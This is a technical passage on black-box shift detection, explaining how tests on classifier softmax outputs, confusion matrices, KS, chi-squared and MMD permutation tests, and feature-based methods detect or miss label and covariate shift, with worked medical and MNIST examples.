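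Softmax outputs often solve this problem. Suppose that 2% of patients have the rare disease, and that the classifier gives it an average probability of 20% for those patients and 1.6% for everyone else. This probability never exceeds 50% for any patient, so the hard predictions do not change if the disease becomes more common. But if the disease's prevalence rises to 10%, its average predicted probability across all patients rises from about 2.0% to 3.4%, which a test on the softmax outputs can detect.

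Ber and Haramaty compared the hard and soft matrices on Israeli health records covering 82 conditions, with up to 1,221 recorded symptoms per patient. They removed a random share of the cases of each condition from the source data, then estimated how the conditions' frequencies differed between the 11.3 million source records and 1.9 million target records. They measured error as the distance between the estimated and true frequency ratios, divided by the number of conditions. The error was 0.047 with no correction, 0.034 with the hard matrix and 0.012 with the soft matrix.

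The hard matrix did better than the soft one in another experiment, which covered eight respiratory conditions and also changed the symptoms within each condition, so the label shift assumption no longer held. The error was 0.31 without correction, 0.22 with the soft matrix and 0.18 with the hard one. The proposed explanation for the hard matrix's lower error is that the classes were more balanced. Splitting the patients into five groups by symptoms and applying the soft matrix within each group reduced the error to 0.12.

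If even the soft matrix is singular, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging the classes that the classifier confuses. Users can still estimate the frequency of the merged group and of the other classes, but not the frequency of each class within the group.

### Nearly singular matrices

A confusion matrix estimated from a sample will rarely be exactly singular, even when the true one is, so it is more useful to measure how close the estimate is to singular.

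With two classes, the answer is the difference between the sensitivity and the false positive rate. In the worked example it is 0.85. A poor classifier might flag 30% of pneumonia patients and 25% of everyone else, a difference of 0.05. If the prevalence then doubles from 10% to 20%, the share of flagged patients rises only from 25.5% to 26%. To detect this change with 80% power at a significance level of 0.05, the clinic would need about 120,000 patients in each sample. With the better classifier, it would need about 300. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share also becomes an error of 20 points in the estimated prevalence, compared with about 1.2 points for the better classifier.

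For more classes, the usual measure is the smallest singular value of the matrix, here σ. This is the shortest length to which the matrix can shrink a vector of length one, and it is zero if the matrix is singular. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability and enough source data, the squared error of the estimated ratios is at most

(c / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where n is the number of labelled source inputs, m the number of new inputs, k the number of classes and c a constant. In this formula the matrix contains joint frequencies, p(ŷ = i, y = j), so σ depends on how common the classes are as well as on how well the classifier separates them. Even for a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest class. With ten equally common classes it is 0.1, but if one class makes up 0.1% of the data it is at most 0.001. The bound also grows with ‖w‖, the length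 of the vector of true ratios, which is large when a class that was rare in the source data becomes common. For this reason, Lipton and colleagues recommend building a training set with equal numbers of each class if the future class frequencies are unknown.

*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) addresses the instability by pulling the estimated ratios towards 1, their value when there is no shift. This reduces the effect of noise but may underestimate a real shift.

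Lipton and colleagues also offer a simpler check. They say the soft matrix is invertible if the average probability for each class is higher on inputs of that class than on inputs of any other. Their claim holds for two or three classes but can fail with four. The matrix below meets the condition on average probabilities.

| Probability for | True class A | True class B | True class C | True class D |
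|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

If each class makes up 25% of the data, every class has an average predicted probability of 25%. If A and B each rise to 35% of the data while C and D each fall to 15%, the averages are still 25%. The matrix is singular because its first two columns have the same sum as its last two. The matrix is guaranteed to be invertible if every diagonal entry exceeds 0.5. For hard predictions, this means the classifier is right on more than half the inputs of every class. Many useful classifiers don't meet this condition but still have an invertible matrix, so when the condition fails, the user should compute the smallest singular value.

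### The 2018 experiment on handwritten digits

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They randomly split the training images into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 images each, then removed a fraction δ of the 5s from the training and validation sets but not from the test set. About 9% of MNIST images are 5s, so δ = 0.5 reduced their share of the source data to about 4.7%. This was a pure label shift because the 5s were removed at random.

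They trained a small neural network with 256 neurons for five epochs (passes through the training set), then ran a KS test between its outputs on the validation set and on the test set. For comparison, they ran a kernel B-test directly on the images. The B-test is a faster version of the test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance between distributions. They also ran a test on the true labels of both sets. In practice, this would require labelling the new data, but it shows how much power the labels would have added.

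At δ = 0.5, BBSD had more power than the kernel test and nearly as much as the test on the true labels. At δ = 0.8, BBSD had much less power with a network trained for one epoch than with one trained for five, and the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix was lower after one epoch. The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment was an easy case for BBSD because the label shift assumption held by design, a small network can learn MNIST well, and the shift affected the frequency of a single digit.

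### Where the source labels are used

BBSD's test uses only the classifier's outputs, but training the classifier required labelled source data, and establishing that it was accurate enough to use required more. Labels also let the user estimate the confusion matrix, both to check whether the guarantee for label shift applies and to estimate the new class frequencies.

| Task | Labels for source data | Labels for new data |
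|---|---|---|
| Train and validate the classifier | Yes | No |
| Run the two-sample test | No | No |
| Check that the confusion matrix is invertible | Yes | No |
| Estimate class frequencies under label shift | Yes | No |
| Measure accuracy on the new data directly | No | Yes |

The reference set can therefore be much larger than the labelled part of the source data. Suppose a hospital has 500 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and 20,000 unlabelled ones from the period when it validated the classifier. It can use the classifier's outputs on all 20,000 as the reference set for the test and keep the 500 for the confusion matrix.

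## Choosing the output and the test statistic

The standard procedure tests each class's softmax probability separately. A team can instead test only the predicted class or a single number such as the highest probability, or compare whole softmax vectors in one test. These options discard different information, so the same new data can raise an alarm with one but not another.

### Hard class, full vector or single number

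The hard prediction records only the class with the highest probability. Suppose a digit classifier gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 on every reference image and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other nine. Then dust settles on the scanner, and the probability of the right digit falls to 0.70, with the rest still spread evenly. The right digit still ranks first on every image, so the class counts stay the same and no test on them can detect the dust. The softmax outputs do change. On images of other digits, the probability of "7" rises from about 0.001 to about 0.033. If a tenth of the images are 7s, this gives a KS gap of 0.9 for that class.

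A single KS test on the top probability would also detect the dust, without a Bonferroni correction. However, the top probability doesn't show which class the classifier predicted. If the share of 7s doubles and the classifier recognises every digit with the same confidence, the distribution of the top probability stays the same. In the pneumonia clinic, 95% for "healthy" and 95% for "pneumonia" give the same top probability, so this test could miss an outbreak.

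Entropy is another common single-number summary:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The entropy of the softmax output is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln C when all C classes are equally probable. Unlike the top probability, it distinguishes (0.6, 0.4, 0) from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), whose entropies are 0.67 and 0.95, but it ignores which class has which probability. With two classes, entropy depends only on the top probability and falls as the top probability rises, so a KS test gives the same result on either. Guan and colleagues list entropy, confidence and class frequencies among the outputs to monitor when labels are missing.

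The per-class KS tests use the whole vector but ignore how its probabilities combine within one input. Suppose a classifier with classes A, B and C produces these three outputs equally often:

(0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6)

After a shift, it produces these instead:

(0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6)

Every class has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 equally often before and after the change, so none of the KS tests can detect it. But the runner-up to A used to be B and is now C, and the other runners-up have changed in the same way. Only a test on whole vectors can detect this. The table shows which changes each test can detect with enough data.

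| Change | Hard class | Top probability | KS per class | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls, predicted classes stay the same | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More 7s, recognised with the same confidence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The usual runner-up to "4" is 7 instead of 9 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runner-ups rotate as in the A, B, C example | No | No | No | Yes |

Papers also differ in what they call BBSD. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies neural networks for tabular data, it means per-class KS tests with Bonferroni correction. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes it as using the confusion matrix to find changes in class frequencies, and includes a separate KS test on entropy. Results reported for "BBSD" may therefore come from different tests.

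### The chi-squared test for class counts

For hard predictions, Rabanser and colleagues use Pearson's chi-squared test. The user makes a table with one row for the reference set, one for the new data and a column per class. If O is the observed count in a cell and E the count expected there without a shift, then

X² = sum over all cells of (O − E)² / E

E is the row total times the column total, divided by the total number of inputs. If there is no shift, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

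Suppose the digit classifier predicts each digit 50 times among 500 reference images. Among 500 new images, it predicts "7" 100 times and every other digit 44 or 45 times. The expected number of 7s is 75 in each row, so the two cells for "7" contribute 25² / 75 each, or about 16.7 together. The other digits add about 3.0. The total of 19.6 exceeds the threshold of 16.9 for nine degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.02.

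If the classifier is nearly certain about every digit, the per-class KS procedure just misses this doubling, with a gap of 0.100 against a threshold of 0.110. The chi-squared test combines all the classes in one statistic, so it needs no Bonferroni correction. It has an advantage when the shift changes only the class frequencies and the classifier is confident. In the benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues, which also included many changes to the images, the KS tests on softmax outputs detected more shifts than the chi-squared test did.

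The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least five per cell. With 1,000 equally common classes and 500 inputs in each sample, the expected count is only 0.5 per cell. The user can then merge classes or compute the p-value with a permutation test.

### MMD and the permutation test

Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole vectors, using a kernel k(a, b) that measures how similar two of them are. Rabanser and colleagues use

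k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where σ is the median distance between points in the pooled data. The kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. For reference outputs a_1 to a_n and new outputs b_1 to b_m, the estimate is

MMD² = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(a_i, a_j) + 1/(m(m − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(b_i, b_j) − 2/(nm) Σ_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last is minus twice the average similarity between the samples. Without a shift, all three averages have the same expected value, so the result should be near zero.

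How far from zero it can get by chance depends on the data, so the user estimates this with a permutation test:

1. Compute MMD² for the real reference and new outputs.
2. Pool all the outputs, shuffle them, call the first n "reference" and the rest "new", and compute MMD² again.
3. Repeat step 2 B times.
4. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

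If 12 of 999 shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13 / 1,000 = 0.013.

The test works because the pooled outputs are exchangeable when there is no shift and the inputs are independent, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The real split is then one of many equally likely splits. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this keeps the false alarm rate at or below α at any sample size. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) adds that a random selection of B shuffles is enough, and that when B is large, the test has almost as much power as one that uses every possible shuffle.

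A small B limits how low the p-value can go. With 100 shuffles, the number used in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), the p-value from the formula above can't go below 1 / 101, or about 0.0099. That is low enough for a single test at the 0.05 level. But Roschewitz and colleagues also propose combining the C KS tests on the outputs with one MMD test on image features, using a Bonferroni correction over all C + 1 p-values. With ten classes, the level for each test is about 0.0045, so the MMD test could never raise an alarm with fewer than 219 shuffles.

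The main drawback of MMD is the amount of computation it requires. With 500 outputs on each side there are 499,500 pairs, and doubling both samples roughly quadruples that number. The user can compute the kernel values once and reuse them for every shuffle, but Rabanser and colleagues still used at most 1,000 new inputs in their kernel tests. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) changes the statistic so that it needs no shuffling, which makes the test hundreds of times faster but reduces its power by about a factor of √2. *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (2024) keeps the permutation test, with its guarantee for any sample size, and reduces the computation it needs.

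### Two classes, ten classes and a thousand

With two classes, both KS tests give the same gap, so correcting for two tests wastes power. With 500 inputs on each side, the correction raises the threshold from 0.086 to 0.094, and the user would need about 19% more inputs to make up for this. Software that applies the Bonferroni correction by default should therefore receive only one of the two columns. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs its KS test on a single classifier score, so the problem doesn't arise. In the combined test by Roschewitz and colleagues, a two-class task gives three p-values, two of them identical, so dividing α by two would be enough.

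This shortcut doesn't extend to three or more classes. Each probability is still one minus the sum of the others, but its distribution can't be determined from their separate distributions, so dropping a class can hide a shift.

Adding classes raises the threshold slowly, because the number of classes enters the formula only through a logarithm. With 500 inputs on each side, going from 10 classes to 1,000 raises the threshold from about 0.110 to 0.146. Increasing the sample to about 885 inputs on each side would bring it back to 0.110. For a shift that affects most images, such as the dust on the scanner, the higher threshold hardly matters.

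A shift confined to one rare class is much harder to detect. If each of 1,000 classes makes up 0.1% of the data and the classifier is nearly certain about every input, one class would have to grow to almost 15% of the new data before its gap reached the threshold of 0.146. Merging classes can help if related ones tend to become more common together, because a group's gap includes the change in all its members. Adding up the probabilities within 20 groups also lowers the threshold to 0.116. The user should choose the groups before looking at the new data.

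The Anderson-Darling statistic, one of the tests that Lipton and colleagues suggest for classifier outputs, can replace the KS statistic. Dolin and colleagues recommend it for shifts in rare events because it is better at detecting differences in the tails. The high probabilities for a rare class lie in the upper tail. The statistic sums the squared gaps between the two samples' cumulative distributions, giving more weight to gaps near the ends. A gap at the 99th percentile of the pooled values gets about 25 times the weight of an equal gap at the median.

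Very small samples make the Bonferroni correction stricter than intended, because the gap can take only a few values. With ten inputs on each side and ten classes, each test has a significance level of 0.005. A gap of 0.7 has a p-value of 0.012 and a gap of 0.8 has a p-value of 0.002, so an alarm requires a gap of at least 0.8, and the overall false alarm rate is at most about 2%. With 32 dimensions, the rate is at most 0.7%. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which reran part of the benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues, suggests this as a reason why one method's detection rate at ten inputs differed from the original by 0.14. But the same method's rate differed by almost as much at 1,000 inputs, which the paper could not fully explain.

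Permutation can replace the Bonferroni correction too. The user shuffles whole softmax vectors between the two samples, computes the KS gap for every class and records the largest. Repeating this shows how large the largest gap gets by chance. Shuffling whole vectors preserves the dependence between classes, whereas the Bonferroni correction has to allow for the worst possible dependence. With ten classes and 500 inputs in each sample, the permutation threshold will be between the single-test threshold of 0.086 and the Bonferroni threshold of 0.110. With two classes, it equals the single-test threshold. The method also works when there are ties.

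### Probabilities near 0 and 1

Because the KS test uses only the order of the values, a move from 0.001 to 0.004 counts as much as one from 0.3 to 0.7 if both change the order equally. The test is therefore sensitive to early losses of confidence, but also to changes too small to affect any decision.

MMD depends on distances, so it is affected by softmax outputs crowding near 0 and 1, and the effect varies with the class frequencies. With ten equally common digits, 90% of pairs of images show different digits, and their softmax vectors are about 1.41 apart, so σ is also about 1.41. Two images of the same digit with top probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 then have a similarity above 0.999, while images of two different digits have a similarity of about 0.24. This makes MMD close to a comparison of class frequencies, which may partly explain why MMD on softmax outputs detected fewer shifts than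 the per-class KS tests in the benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues.

In a clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia, by contrast, 82% of pairs belong to the same class and the median distance is small, so the kernel responds to much finer differences. Its exact formula also begins to matter. Rabanser and colleagues divide the squared distance by σ, while *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* divides it by 2σ². If σ is 0.02 in both, two outputs 0.02 apart have a similarity of 0.98 under the first formula and 0.61 under the second.

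Taking logarithms of the probabilities before computing MMD spreads out the values near 0, so that 0.001 and 0.01 are as far apart as 0.1 and 1. It also magnifies noise in tiny probabilities, so the user should compare MMD with and without logarithms on source data before choosing.

Rounding can hide a shift entirely. To two decimals, 0.001 and 0.004 are both 0.00, so if every input's probability moved from one to the other, the KS gap would be zero. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has the same effect near 1. With two classes, the softmax function returns exactly 1 for the higher-scoring class once its score exceeds the other by about 17, although the other class's small probability is still stored accurately. If most patients are healthy, testing the "pneumonia" column is therefore safer.

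### Rescaling the confidence

Teams often improve calibration by temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a constant T before applying the softmax function. This doesn't change the hard predictions. With two classes, each probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and dividing every difference by T keeps the inputs in the same order. The KS gap therefore doesn't change, provided the team rescales both samples.

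With three or more classes the order can change. The table shows the probability of class A for two inputs.

| Scores for A, B, C | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

At T = 1 the second input has the higher probability of A, but at T = 2 the first one does. Rescaling can therefore raise or lower the KS gap for a class, which can trigger or remove an alarm when the gap is near the threshold. Rescaling changes MMD even with two classes, because it alters the distances between outputs. The user should fix T on source data before looking at the new data.

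### Several images of the same patient

The KS formula and ordinary permutation both assume independent inputs. Suppose a two-class task has 500 images on each side, two from each of 250 patients, and the classifier gives both images of a patient the same output. The formula still sets the threshold at 0.086, as if all 500 values were independent. Because each side has only 250 independent values, chance alone produces a gap that large about 29% of the time. With four identical outputs per patient, each side has only 125 patients, and the false alarm rate is about 72%.

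Real images of one patient differ somewhat, so the effect is usually smaller. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (Chen, Liu and Zidek, 2020) studies the effect in measurements of lumber strength, where pieces from the same mill resemble each other. In its simulations, the t-test and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test raised too many false alarms when they treated the observations as independent. Permutation tests that accounted for the grouping, including ones based on the same two statistics, controlled the false alarm rate.

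The user can fix this by shuffling patients instead of images, so that all of a patient's images move together between "reference" and "new", and recomputing the largest KS gap or MMD² after each shuffle. The shuffled data then keep the similarity within patients found in the real data, so the p-value accounts for it. Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole four-image exams this way for their MMD test on mammogram features, and its false alarm rate stayed near 5%, unlike that of their KS test on the outputs. The two tests also used different representations of the images, but the difference in false alarm rates is consistent with the grouping explanation.

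Shuffling groups works only if the groups are comparable. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, allow two groups to be swapped only if they have the same size and internal structure. Roschewitz and colleagues met this condition by using only exams with exactly four images and keeping one exam per patient. A clinic whose patients have different numbers of images can shuffle those with the same number among themselves. Averaging each patient's outputs avoids this shuffling, but an average of four outputs varies less than a single output, so a change in the number of images per patient could itself cause an alarm.

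If a patient appears in both the reference set and the new data, the two visits are also related. Chen and colleagues handle such cases by swapping the two observations with probability one half. They shuffle the remaining units, which appear only once, among themselves.

These restrictions reduce the number of possible shuffles, as *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) also warns, and with a few large groups the test can become useless. If the images come from three reference hospitals and three new ones, and images from the same hospital resemble each other, there are only 20 ways to split the six hospitals into two groups of three. Swapping the two groups leaves the KS gap unchanged, so the p-value cannot be below 2 / 20 = 0.10, however many images each hospital contributes. With four hospitals on each side, the minimum is 2 / 70, or about 0.029.

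## What the outputs hide and what they make easier to see

A classifier's softmax output contains much less information than the input it came from. Some shifts therefore don't change the distribution of outputs at all, so no test on the outputs can detect them. Other shifts are much easier to detect in a few class probabilities than in thousands of pixel values.

### Many inputs share one output

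An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values. Its softmax output has ten probabilities that sum to one, so only nine of them can vary freely. So there are at least 775 independent ways to change any image slightly that leave its output the same, to a first approximation.

If a shift only replaces inputs with others that have the same output, no test on the outputs can detect it. For example, suppose a digit classifier gives a 7 the same output with or without a bar through the stem. If most 7s in the old data have no bar and most in the new data have one, the outputs stay the same even though the images have changed. Training tends to make a classifier ignore differences like this because they don't affect the correct answer.

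The total variation distance (TV) measures how much information the outputs lose. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set:

TV(p, q) = maximum over all sets A of |p(A) − q(A)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The data-processing inequality states that passing data through a fixed function cannot increase this distance:

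TV(p(ŷ), q(ŷ)) ≤ TV(p(x), q(x))

The proof uses the sets f⁻¹(S) from the argument about labels. Any set S of outputs has the same probability as the set of inputs f⁻¹(S), under both p and q, so the difference between p and q on S is at most TV(p(x), q(x)). The true KS gap for a class (the gap with unlimited data) is at most TV(p(ŷ), q(ŷ)), because it compares p and q only on sets of the form "probability at most t".

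Under label shift, the outputs may lose nothing. Suppose the softmax outputs are exactly the true class probabilities on source data. With w_j = q(y = j) / p(y = j) as before,

q(x) / p(x) = Σ_j w_j p(y = j | x)

The right-hand side depends on x only through the softmax output, so all inputs with the same output become more or less common by the same factor. The two distances are therefore equal. Real softmax outputs only approximate the true probabilities, but this equality helps explain why BBSD suits label shift.

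### A worked example with 1,000 dimensions

By the inequality, the inputs always differ at least as much as the outputs. Testing the inputs can still be the worse choice, because the data are limited and there are many possible differences to look for.

Suppose each input has 1,000 independent dimensions, each normally distributed with a known variance of 1. A two-class classifier's output depends only on the input's position along one direction in this space. The user has 200 reference inputs and 200 new ones, and chooses a significance level of 0.05. Consider two tests:

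- The output test compares the mean position along the classifier's direction in the two samples. (A KS test would have somewhat less power here.)
- The full test computes the difference between the sample means in every dimension, then adds up the 1,000 squared differences.

First, suppose the mean shifts by 0.3 along the classifier's direction. The difference between two sample means has a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.1, so the shift is three standard errors and the output test detects it about 85% of the time. The full test also includes 999 dimensions of noise. If we divide each squared difference by its variance, the sum has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45 when there is no shift. The shift raises the mean by only 9, so the full test detects it 7 to 8% of the time.

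If the mean shifts by 2 at right angles to the classifier's direction, positions along that direction keep the same distribution, so the output test raises an alarm only 5% of the time, its false alarm rate. The sum of squares rises by 400 on average, almost nine standard deviations, so the full test nearly always detects the shift.

| Mean shift | TV, inputs | TV, outputs | Output test | Full test |
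|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 along the classifier's direction | 0.12 | 0.12 | 85% | 7–8% |
| 2 at right angles to it | 0.68 | 0 | 5% | Over 99% |

A user who is worried about both shifts can run both tests at a level of 0.025 each. This lowers the output test's detection rate for the first shift only slightly, from 85% to about 78%, and the full test still nearly always detects the second shift, which the output test misses.

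### How power falls as dimensions are added

The full test gets weaker as the number of irrelevant dimensions grows. The table shows its power against the same shift of 0.3 in one direction, again with 200 inputs on each side.

| Dimensions | Power of the full test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 7–8% |

This pattern depends on how the shift scales with the number of dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, found that earlier experiments had given conflicting impressions because some moved the mean in one dimension and others moved it in all of them. They propose that a fair comparison should keep the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence constant. The KL divergence measures how much evidence each input provides, on average, for telling the two distributions apart. For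 two normal distributions whose means differ by δ and whose variance is σ² in every dimension, it is

KL = ‖δ‖² / (2σ²)

With σ = 1, a shift of (1, 0, …, 0) has a KL divergence of 0.5 in any number of dimensions, but a shift of (1, 1, …, 1) has a divergence of d/2 in d dimensions, so it gets easier to detect as d grows. When Reddi and colleagues kept the divergence constant, the power of MMD fell as the dimension grew for every kernel width they tried.

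Real shifts don't have to meet this condition. A new scanner may alter every pixel slightly, a shift closer to (1, 1, …, 1). If the mean shifts by 0.05 in every dimension, a test with 200 inputs on each side detects it about 8% of the time with one dimension and more than 99% of the time with 1,000. Testing raw inputs is therefore weakest when the change affects only a few directions, and can work well for small changes across the whole image.

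MMD had a reputation for working well in high dimensions because the usual bound on its estimation error doesn't depend on the dimension. Reddi and colleagues accept the bound but show that the true MMD² shrinks as the dimension d grows. For the normal distributions above, with KL divergence held constant, it falls roughly as 1/d if the kernel has the usual width (the median distance) and exponentially if the kernel is much narrower. Lipton and colleagues cite this work for their claim that two-sample tests in high dimensions are "exponentially harder", but Reddi and colleagues conclude that power falls polynomially.

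Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derive a formula for the power. For small shifts and n inputs on each side, it is approximately

power ≈ Φ(−1.645 + nΨ² / √(8d))

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, Ψ is the length of the shift in standard deviations, and 1.645 corresponds to a significance level of 0.05. To keep the same power with four times as many dimensions, the user needs twice as much data. In the worked example, the full test would need about 2,800 inputs on each side to match the output test's 85%. Faster tests need even more. For a kernel test whose computation grows only in proportion to the sample size, Reddi and Ramdas, in *On the High Dimensional Power of a Linear-Time Two Sample Test*, show that power approaches 100% if the sample grows faster than the dimension.

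A different test on the inputs wouldn't do much better. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for large d, no test can guarantee more power than this formula gives against a shift of known length but unknown direction, and MMD with a wide Gaussian kernel achieves that power. The output test has more power against shifts along the classifier's direction only because the classifier fixes that direction in advance, and the trade-off is 5% power against shifts at right angles to it.

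The formula doesn't apply directly to images. The proofs assume that no small set of directions dominates the variance, but Rabanser and colleagues report that 32 directions account for roughly 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. The general point still holds, because a classifier has learned from labelled data which directions matter for its task, and a test on raw inputs doesn't use that information.

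### Changes that cancel

Two changes that would each affect the outputs can also cancel each other out. In the clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the classifier flags 13.5% of patients. Suppose that in spring the prevalence halves to 5%, and at the same time a new X-ray machine raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 9.5%. The sensitivity is still 90%, so the flagged share is

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.0947 × 0.95 ≈ 0.135

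A test on hard predictions cannot detect this change, however many patients the clinic sees. Yet the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia has fallen from two thirds to one third, and accuracy has fallen from 94.5% to about 90.5%.

Softmax outputs may reveal the change. Suppose the classifier gives every sick patient it flags a pneumonia probability above 0.9, and every healthy patient it flags a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The share of patients above 0.9 then falls from 9% to 4.5%. However, a KS gap of 0.045 reaches the threshold only with about 1,800 patients in each sample. And if sick and healthy flagged patients get similar probabilities, the softmax outputs are no better than the hard predictions.

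Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but even partial cancellation makes a change harder to detect. If the prevalence halves and nothing else changes, the flagged share falls to 9.25%, and the clinic needs about 870 patients on each side of the comparison to detect the change with 80% power at a significance level of 0.05. If the false positive rate also rises to 8%, the share falls only to 12.1%, and the clinic needs about 8,900. Roschewitz and colleagues note that changed images and changed prevalence can affect the outputs in similar ways, so one can also offset the other.

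### Unfamiliar inputs with ordinary confidence

A classifier can be just as confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a typical source input lies about 31.6 from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the mean shifts by 20 at right angles to the classifier's direction, the typical distance rises to about 37.4. Nearly every new input then lies outside the range of the source data, but the outputs have exactly the same distribution as before.

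The softmax function also discards the overall level of the raw scores, because it depends only on the differences between them. Scores of 2 and −1 give about (0.95, 0.05), and so do scores of −8 and −11. If a photograph of a cat produced the second pair, the low scores might show that neither class fits, but the softmax output would look like that of an ordinary healthy patient. A user with access to the raw scores could test those instead, which would recover their overall level but not the information that earlier layers have discarded.

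### Features: between inputs and outputs

A neural network computes its output in stages, and each layer can discard information. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

TV(outputs) ≤ TV(features) ≤ TV(inputs)

Features can therefore reveal shifts that the outputs hide. They usually have fewer dimensions than the inputs but more than the outputs, so the test may again have to find a small difference among many irrelevant numbers.

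*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) reduces the features to one number per class. It takes the values entering one of the network's later layers and averages them over the training images in each class. For a new image, it measures the distance between the image's values and each class average, giving more weight to values with larger connections to the next layer. An image from a ten-class task thus has ten distances, which *MAGDiff* tests the way BBSD tests the ten probabilities.

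They altered half the images in the shifted data and drew samples of 100 images on each side. These are the detection rates on MNIST, where level VI is the strongest:

| Change to the images | Outputs | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, level IV | 18% | 93% |
| Noise, level VI | 99% | 100% |
| Blur, level IV | 0.4% | 63% |
| Blur, level VI | 5% | 92% |

Blur is the closest example of changed inputs that receive ordinary confidence. It hardly affected accuracy on MNIST, so the change that mostly didn't show up in the outputs was harmless here. With 1,000 images in each sample, both methods always detected blur at level VI.

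The output test was evidently far too conservative on MNIST, perhaps because many probabilities were tied. For the weakest changes, it raised an alarm in 0.1% of samples or fewer, far below the 5% allowed. Part of the difference may therefore come from the test rather than from lost information.

The results on photographs are stronger evidence because the output test did not have this problem there. On ten ImageNet classes, with mild noise on every new image and 500 images on each side, the output test detected the shift 7% of the time and the feature test 93%. The feature test's advantage was sometimes small. On CIFAR-10, with strong blur on half the images and 200 images on each side, the rates were 86% and 96%.

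Layers further from the output tended to work better, as the inequality suggests. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the average detection rate over all settings was 46.2% for the outputs, 44.9% for the last layer and 53.7% for the third from last. The last layer did slightly worse than the outputs even though it contains at least as much information.

For label shift, Arnal and colleagues found no advantage in using features. This fits the equation for q(x) / p(x), which implies that accurate class probabilities contain everything relevant to a label shift. Testing the ten probabilities and the ten distances together also gave unimpressive results, which they attribute to the stricter Bonferroni correction.

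### How rare are blind cases?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is trivial to construct a shift their methods cannot detect. They suggest that such shifts "may be exceedingly unlikely" in a non-adversarial setting, but call this speculation. They also say that their approach does not defend against worst-case attacks.

A proof by Arnal and colleagues supports the reply for shifts that are exactly invisible. If a shifted distribution leaves the outputs unchanged, moving a tiny fraction of its probability from one region of inputs to a point where the classifier gives a different output changes the output distribution. A tiny change can therefore make any exactly invisible shift visible, while a visible shift stays visible if the change is small enough. The proof requires only that the classifier is continuous and does not give the same output for every input.

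But a shift that changes the outputs may still be almost impossible to detect. If moving 1% of the probability creates a KS gap of 0.01, a two-class test needs about 37,000 inputs in each sample before the expected gap reaches the threshold. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that their result guarantees nothing about the size of the change in the outputs. In practice, a user with 500 inputs has as much trouble detecting a shift that barely changes the outputs as one that doesn't change them at all.

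The proof also covers all possible distributions, whereas real shifts have particular causes. A good classifier learns to ignore many of these causes, such as lighting, handwriting style or scanner settings, so its outputs may hide common shifts more often than expected by chance. The results on blur and noise suggest this, and output tests have also missed shifts in scanner and in patient sex in medical images.

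The reply is therefore reasonable for exact blindness but too optimistic about near-blindness. It doesn't apply to spam or fraud detection, where people deliberately craft inputs that the classifier will treat as ordinary. If an output test detects no shift there, that is poor evidence that the inputs are unchanged.

### What no unlabelled test can detect

Testing features or raw inputs can reduce these blind spots, except the one for concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged. Any unlabelled test bases its decision on a set of reference inputs and a set of new inputs. If q(x) = p(x), both sets have the same distribution as they would without a shift, so the test raises an alarm only at its false alarm rate.

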